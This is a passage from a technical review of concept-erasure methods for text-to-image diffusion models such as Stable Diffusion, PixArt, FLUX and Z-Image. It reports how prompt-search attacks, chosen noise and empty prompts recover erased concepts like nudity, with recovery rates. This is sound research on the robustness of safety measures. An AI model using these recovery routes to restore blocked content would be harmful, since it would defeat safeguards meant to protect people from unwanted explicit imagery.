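Using pictures to erase concepts predates VisualErase. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) argued that text-based methods make a model behave as if it couldn't understand a prompt but leave its visual concepts in place. Their method, DUO, uses pairs of nude and clothed pictures to train the model to denoise the clothed picture better and the nude one worse than a frozen copy does. They left cross-attention untrained to make the erasure depend less on text.

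DUO also needed a term to protect other images, because ordinary pictures became unrecognisable without it. Park and colleagues applied this term only at pure noise, where the latent contains nothing of the concept, so that it wouldn't interfere with the erasure. For nudity, DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts in each of three text attacks and kept the FID at 13.65, compared with 13.52 for the original model. Park and colleagues didn't test DUO with chosen noise or half-finished pictures.

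Co-Erasing, from *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), keeps ESD's target but describes the concept with a picture as well as a word. The original model generates the pictures, and a temporary set of cross-attention layers feeds them to the denoiser during training. A refinement step uses the word to pick out the relevant part of each picture, so that erasing churches doesn't also erase the trees around them. The table shows the results for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk.

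| Description of the concept | Recovered by prompt search | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Ten words | 29.7% | 17.8 |
| One word and pictures | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| One word and refined pictures | 17.0% | 18.8 |

Using pictures helped, but without refinement it worked no better than adding nine words and did more harm to other images. Li and colleagues argue that adding words soon stops helping, although recovery of the erased concept was 38.1% with seven words and lower with ten.

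Co-Erasing is closer to ESD than to VisualErase, even though it uses pictures. The picture, like the word, specifies which concept the denoiser should move away from. The loss still applies only when the model receives a description of the concept, and it doesn't train the unconditional prediction. If the Van Gogh result holds more widely, chosen noise and an empty prompt should often bring the concept back. But Co-Erasing fine-tunes the whole U-Net, so spillover could be larger than it was in VisualErase's attention layers. Li and colleagues tested only prompts and learned text vectors, so their results can't show whether the concept would come back this way.

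## Does the argument hold for models without separate cross-attention?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Many newer open models replace the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and represents each patch as a token. Some of these transformers still have cross-attention layers. Others process text and image tokens in the same attention layer, which makes it harder to distinguish the text pathway from the visual pathway.

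### A transformer that keeps cross-attention

PixArt is a transformer, but text enters it through cross-attention, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the argument applies to it unchanged. Xiang and colleagues tested this in their TINA+ paper. Nobody had published an erased version of PixArt, so they used ESD to erase parachutes from it themselves. The erased model then drew no recognisable parachutes from ordinary prompts, but it drew them from chosen noise and an empty prompt in 42 of 50 cases.

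The recovery rate for parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD was also 84%. With only 50 pictures, PixArt's true rate could be from about 71% to 92%, so the exact match means little. Xiang and colleagues give no rate for PixArt before erasure and no results for text attacks on it. They ran their untrained-network control only on a U-Net, so the false-alarm rate for a transformer is unknown.

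### Inside a joint-attention block

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 instead uses *joint attention*, which joins the text and image tokens into one sequence.

Let X be the image tokens that enter a block and Y the text tokens. In a *dual-stream* block, each kind of token has its own weights:

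Q = [X · W_Q,image ; Y · W_Q,text]

The semicolon means the block stacks the two sets of queries. It computes the keys K and values V in the same way, then applies the usual attention formula to the whole sequence. The product QKᵀ has four parts.

| Queries from | Keys from | Effect | Closest equivalent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | Parts of the picture affect one another | Self-attention |
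| Image | Text | The words affect the picture | Cross-attention |
| Text | Text | The words affect one another | The text encoder |
| Text | Image | The picture affects the text tokens | None |

After attention, a dual-stream block again uses separate weights for text and image, so the two mix only in the attention step. A *single-stream* block uses the same weights for both. FLUX contains both kinds. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z-Image, an open model with six billion parameters, uses only single-stream blocks.

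The argument is harder to apply to joint-attention models because the picture changes the text tokens. Unlike the fixed text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, these tokens depend on the latent as well as the prompt after the first block, even when the prompt is empty. If a church is taking shape, the blank prompt's tokens can pick up features of the church and pass them back to the picture in a later block. The text side of the network may therefore help form the image, and editing it could weaken the image prior. None of the studies of these models measures the size of this effect.

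The training target is also different, but this matters less. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use rectified flow, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the denoiser predicts the velocity v = ε − z₀ instead of the noise. Since z₀ = zₜ − t · v, a velocity prediction also gives an estimate of the clean latent. The example with two possible images works as before, with signal scale 1 − t and noise scale t. For a latent at the concept's mean, a 1% prior probability of the concept rises to about 7% at t = 0.5 and to 99.8% at t = 0.3. So in these models too, a partly denoised image can supply the information missing from the prompt.

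### Edits before the text meets the image

The proof for text-encoder edits requires only that the denoiser stay the same, so it also holds for models with joint attention. Blocking a concept this way may be harder in Stable Diffusion 3 than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders and a concept removed from one could still reach the denoiser through another.

In a joint-attention model, the text tokens change from block to block, so a closed-form edit like UCE's is no longer equivalent to a single linear map on the text vectors.

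Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, avoid this problem on FLUX by editing its embedding layers instead of its attention blocks. UCE balances erasure against preservation, but Double Projections treats preservation as a strict requirement. For a concept vector c, a replacement c* and old weights W₀, it calculates

ΔW = W₀(c* − c) · xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖², where x = Uᵀc

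The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction perpendicular to all the preserved vectors. For any preserved vector p, Uᵀp is zero, so the output for p does not change. The concept's output becomes the same as its replacement's. The formula fails only if c is a linear combination of the preserved vectors, because x is then zero.

As long as the edited layers process only text, the rest of the denoiser is unchanged, and the proof for text-encoder edits applies to the image prior here too. If the preserved list also includes the empty prompt's vectors, the unconditional prediction stays exactly the same.

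Semantic Steering doesn't change the model's weights. It uses a single vector to steer generation away from the concept, so anyone who runs the model without that vector gets the original denoiser.

### Fine-tuning FLUX

*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes FLUX.1 [dev], an open 12-billion-parameter version of FLUX. It trains a small adapter on the query and key weights for text tokens in the dual-stream blocks and keeps the weights that process image tokens frozen.

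The main loss uses ESD's target, with velocities in place of noise predictions. A second loss reduces attention to the concept's tokens. Both apply when the prompt names the concept, so the method, like ESD, is keyed to text. Further losses protect unrelated concepts.

Fan and colleagues also adapted older methods to FLUX. They counted exposed body parts in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, then tested several of the methods with UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt search.

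| Method | Exposed body parts detected | FID | Recovered by prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1 [dev]) | 605 | 21.32 | not reported |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 76.1% |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 70.6% |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 79.8% |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 68.8% |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 78.0% |

These methods leave FLUX open to text attacks. Even the best result against the prompt search was a recovery rate of 68.8%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the most informative models were those that resisted text attacks but gave way to chosen noise. That comparison isn't possible with the models in this table, because none of them resists text attacks. Fan and colleagues adapted AdvUnlearn to FLUX, where it left 203 detections, but they report no prompt search against it.

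A low recovery rate from some other text attacks would also be weak evidence that an erasure on FLUX is robust. Ring-A-Bell looks for a direction in the text vectors that represents the concept. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CLIP words closest to the direction for nudity included "nude" and "naked", while for T5, the text encoder that FLUX relies on, the closest words were ones such as "matter" and "taking". Ring-A-Bell recovered the concept from the ESD-x version of FLUX in only 11% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the prompt search. This low rate probably reflects a poor attack more than a thorough erasure.

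The same 2025 paper argues that erasure on FLUX works largely by suppressing attention to the concept's tokens, and it restores erased concepts by retraining a small set of text-side weights. This fits the argument, but the retraining result is open to the same objection as other relearning tests.

### When text and image share every weight

When Jiang and colleagues applied ESD or the earlier version of EraseAnything++ directly to Z-Image, the model produced only noise, whichever layers they trained. They attribute this to text and image sharing weights, so that a change meant for the word "nude" also changes how the model processes every patch of the picture.

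The earlier calculation of spillover supports this explanation. Image tokens pass through those weights under every prompt, so training on one prompt can disturb the output for every other prompt. But a model that draws only noise has lost its general ability to draw, so the collapse doesn't show that fine-tuning removed nudity in particular.

Z-Erase prevents the collapse by applying its update only to text tokens:

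- image tokens: output = X · W
- text tokens: output = Y · (W + ΔW)

This gives a single-stream model separate weights for text and image, but only for the edit. The visual computation keeps its original weights.

Z-Erase also adds a preservation loss. One term compares the edited model's velocity for an empty prompt with the original's:

average of ‖v_new(zₜ, t, ∅) − v(zₜ, t, ∅)‖²

Z-Erase trains the model to keep its empty-prompt prediction unchanged, and a second term does the same for prompts about unrelated concepts. VisualErase instead trains the empty-prompt prediction to remove the concept from the picture. If Z-Erase's training latents include half-formed pictures of the concept, its empty-prompt term directly preserves the model's ability to finish them.

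Z-Erase reduced detections of nudity on the I2P prompts from 649 with the original model to 148 without the preservation loss and 161 with it. Adding the loss lowered the FID from 30.04 to 26.46, close to the original model's 26.33. Designers therefore have a good practical reason to protect the unconditional prediction, even though doing so probably also preserves the concept.

Z-Erase does not fully withstand text attacks either. On 285 prompts for nudity, the recovery rate was 10.5% without an attack. The attacks that Jiang and colleagues tried, one of which retrains weights, raised it to between 24.6% and 42.8%.

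### The empty prompt after guidance distillation

*Guidance distillation* trains a second model, the student, to produce in one run what classifier-free guidance computes in two:

v_student(zₜ, t, c, s) ≈ v(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [v(zₜ, t, c) − v(zₜ, t, ∅)]

The guidance scale s becomes an input to the student. FLUX.1 [dev] is distilled this way, so its sampler doesn't compute a separate unconditional prediction.

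The student can still have an image prior. If c is the empty prompt, the bracketed term is zero, so the target is the original unconditional prediction for any value of s. A student that saw empty prompts during distillation should therefore have learned that prediction. If the developers left out empty prompts, this loss doesn't ensure a sensible response to them, though the student may have kept one from earlier training.

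ESD's target has the same overall effect on an ideal student as on an ordinary model. The student's prediction for "nudity" already includes the factor s, so the target becomes

v(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · s · [v(zₜ, t, c) − v(zₜ, t, ∅)]

This matches what the sampler computes for an ordinary ESD model, where guidance supplies the factor s after the edit.

Distillation does change how erasing a concept from the unconditional prediction affects prompted images. Ordinary guidance magnifies errors in that prediction, but a distilled model never subtracts it, so errors in it affect prompted images only if the weight changes that caused them also alter prompted predictions. Training on the empty prompt, as VisualErase does, might therefore do less harm to other images in FLUX. But it would also be less effective at removing the concept from prompted images if the erasure didn't carry over to other prompts.

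Testing is harder because a poor picture from an erased FLUX model with an empty prompt may mean only that the student handles empty prompts badly. The student therefore has to pass the same test before erasure. Inversion may also be less accurate, because distilled models often use fewer and larger steps. Jiang and colleagues ran Z-Image Turbo with nine steps, whereas TINA+ used 50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Testing with half-made pictures would again be safer.

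### The missing latent tests

The closest thing to such a test on FLUX is a small pilot in the SAE-Audit paper. Shi and colleagues used Double Projections to erase the English springer, a dog breed, from FLUX.1-schnell, replacing it with "cat". They then took a direction from the original model, added it to the edited model's image-token activations, and generated 48 images.

| Condition | Images that passed the detector | Average probability of a springer |
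|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26 of 48 | 0.276 |
| Erased model | 6 of 48 | 0.062 |
| Erased model with a random direction | 8 of 48 | 0.107 |
| Erased model with the springer direction | 11 of 48 | 0.142 |

This is weak evidence that the erased model can still draw a springer. The springer direction produced only three more detections than the random one, and the random direction produced more than half as large a gain in average probability. The probe may also have been poor, because Shi and colleagues trained its sparse autoencoders for 500 steps, compared with 8,000 in their main study. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the edit removed the springer. The images also came from ordinary prompts and random noise, so the pilot doesn't test whether FLUX can draw the dog without the word.

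None of these studies reports testing an erased joint-attention model with chosen starting noise, a half-finished picture or an empty prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Z-Image, the argument that the image prior survives therefore relies on which weights the edits change and which prompts they train on. Z-Erase would be a good first test, because its loss was designed to keep the empty-prompt prediction unchanged. If it still couldn't complete a half-finished picture of the erased concept with an empty prompt, while the original model could, the argument would need revising for joint attention.
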